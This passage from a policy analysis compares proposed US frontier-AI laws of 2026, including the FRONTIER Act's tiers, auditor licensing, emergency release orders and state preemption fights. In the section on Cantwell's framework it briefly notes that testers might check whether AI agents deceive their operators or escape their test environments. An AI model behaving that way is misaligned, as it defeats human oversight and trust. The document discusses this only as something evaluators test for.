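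The center would therefore gain binding authority over the testers but very little over the developers. Its own evaluations would stay voluntary, so a company could refuse to show the center a model but would have to open its records to a private firm the center had licensed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026) defends using private organizations as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That comparison is fair for the center on its present budget, which Trahan's office puts at $15 million a year, but less so for the center the draft would create, which could pay competitive salaries.

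### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill moves licensing from the center to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It also drops the center's legal basis, $100 million and special pay rates.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for setting up the new office in a single line of the definitions. The bill provides no money for the office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Keeping the center out of regulation may preserve its candid relations with developers. But the under secretary would need people who understand model evaluations, and the center is the obvious place in the Commerce Department to find them.

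The bill sorts developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train into tiers, using their finances over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also register, publish and follow a risk plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
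- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain an IVO.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that the June draft allowed 15 days for incident reports. The new financial tests leave a gap, though, because a company must pass both to reach a higher tier. A rich laboratory that sells nothing would avoid audits and verification, however capable its internal models were. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if better methods let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

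At least every six months, an IVO would report its findings to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the under secretary its response with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. By contrast, the center now discloses little about its tests of American models.

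The bill does not clearly require the company to make the corrections. It penalizes a company that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or doesn't respond, but a company could apparently avoid a penalty by replying on time that it intended to do nothing. One provision directs the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is in the section on licensing IVOs, so it probably applies to them and not to developers.

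The bill also does not require a test before each release. A company could launch a model the day after one report and wait almost six months for the next. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change, and an IVO would have to report within seven days if it decided its earlier approval no longer held. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and that evaluators should review it after an update. Assessments under the FRONTIER Act would mainly cover the company's plans and practices, which makes them a weaker check on any one model, but they would also cover internal use, where the break-ins of summer 2026 began.

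The developer would choose and pay its IVO, which could create a conflict of interest. The bill sets rules on such conflicts and requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on the IVOs' independence. It also makes IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the risk of losing their license would have to keep them honest. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified proved too dangerous. The bill makes an exception if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing.

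### Power to stop a release

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

If an IVO found that a model could guide an attack on the power grid, as in the earlier example, and considered the risk imminent, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The center's testers could still pass on a warning, but the secretary would have to consult only the under secretary. The secretary could then issue a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it.

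Unlike an export letter, the order could stop the release to Americans too. It could also stop a developer from publishing a model's weights if it arrived before they were published. The order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing. The secretary would have to justify the order there, but would also make the final decision. After that, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with new findings.

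A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The ordinary fine would be $1 million a day. A company that only just qualified as very large would be spending about $9 million a day on AI development ($10 billion over three years), so it might accept the ordinary fine during an important launch.

No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. This is a lot of power to give a political appointee, particularly after the administration's feud with Anthropic. But the bill requires written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and conditions for lifting the order, none of which the Commerce Department had to provide in June. The bill is fairly close to the transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe releases that Anthropic had asked for.

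The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to avoid this limit by citing a lesser national security concern in an export letter.

### Cantwell's framework and the November plans

Cantwell's six-point framework, released on October 7, comes closest to requiring the kind of testing the center does. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones, and the government and outside groups would test those models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons risks might need the government's national security expertise, while outside testers might be suited to checking if agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. This division is sensible, although the center's staff have also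 worked on deceptive behavior. The aide left penalties for later negotiations.

In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One of the House plans reported that month would let officials order a developer to correct problems, while keeping stronger state laws. That would fill the FRONTIER Act's largest gap and avoid the main fight over preemption. The plan would still need a way to decide whether a state law was stronger than the federal one or merely different, and companies would certainly dispute that in court.

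The table compares the proposals with the most detailed public terms.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Cantwell framework, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of systems trained with over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with verification for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, with verification for the very large | Developers of frontier models, including open ones |
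| Who tests | Energy Department | IVOs licensed by the center | IVOs licensed by a new under secretary | Government and outside groups |
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes | Yes, by IVOs; the center's own tests stay voluntary | Yes, with reports at least every six months | Yes, continuously |
| Can officials stop a release? | Yes, if the developer does not take part | Only by asking a court to enforce the act's duties | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Not settled |
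| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Civil or criminal, not settled |
| State laws | Left in place | No state laws on model development for three years | No state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | No terms reported |
| Status, December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Introduced, not passed | Principles without bill text |

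### The fight over state laws

The June draft would have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Trahan's office distinguished between laws the draft would "federalize", such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and laws it would preempt, such as California's requirement to publish training data summaries. But the draft itself didn't make that distinction, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In both cases the state would lose its own law. States could still regulate how people use AI, and victims could still sue under ordinary liability law.

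Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify blocking state laws. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

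Trahan's office replied that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. It also said that state attorneys general could receive the companies' reports and enforce the federal rules, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". State enforcement is a good answer to the worry that the federal government won't enforce the law, but it does not help a state legislature that wants to add a requirement in response to a new danger.

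In July the sponsors narrowed preemption to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms that they were still targeting the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive, since whistleblowing is not among the three subjects. The sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent.

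The changes won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in *What They're Saying*, a collection of friendly reactions compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Several of the supporters quoted there also mentioned flaws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

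That last concern is serious because the bill sets no delay for preemption but gives large developers a year to publish their risk plans. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to do the work. If no qualified organization applied, or an unsympathetic under secretary approved none, that duty would never begin, and Illinois still could not enforce its own audit requirement. Kalkar and colleagues find that much of the knowledge and structure needed for a sound system of IVOs does not yet exist. Connecticut has only begun a pilot with up to five IVOs. Congress could fix this problem by delaying preemption until the federal duties take effect.

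In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the first demand, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' risk plans, and it mostly meets the second. It does not meet the third because of its preemption terms. Encode AI signed the letter even though its general counsel had called the bill a step in the right direction, so qualified praise for the bill does not imply acceptance of those terms.

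Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one national rule. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". These laws burden frontier developers less than his phrase suggests, because California's and New York's are similar and apply mainly to companies with large legal departments. The burden could become significant if many more states wrote their own audit rules.

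The White House wants to limit state laws without accepting many federal duties in return. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes the administration's preference for voluntary engagement with industry, and Trump said in September that he already had enough power over AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would not require models to be licensed, an approach Trump rejected in his June order. Large developers would have to register, but officials would have no general power to refuse a complete registration. Any administration may find it harder to accept the bill's limit on the president's use of other powers.

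### The defense bill and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

The annual defense bill is one of the few quick routes left for these measures. Congress treats it as essential, so lawmakers try to attach other legislation to it, and NIST's existing AI mandate became law as part of the defense act for 2021. A short provision making the center permanent could fit, because it has support in both parties and imposes nothing on companies. The FRONTIER Act would be much harder to attach because it includes criminal penalties and limits on the states. In late 2025, Republicans removed a block on state AI laws from that year's defense bill even though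 Trump had demanded the block, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

The November 2026 elections affect the longer-term prospects mainly by deciding which party runs the committees. Roll Call noted in October that a Democratic Senate could return Cantwell to the chair of the Commerce Committee, where her framework could become the starting point for a bill. Under a Republican majority, Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, who has been working on an AI bill without Cantwell, would have more control. Any bill to make testing mandatory would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

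Public opinion favors the sponsors. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI development. Lawmakers face organized pressure from both sides. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the technology industry, planned to spend many millions of dollars to keep Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

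The committee leaders of both parties support some form of independent review. Cruz would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, and Cantwell wants outside groups to test models and audit companies. Compulsory review by private organizations therefore has a better chance of passing than compulsory testing by CAISI.
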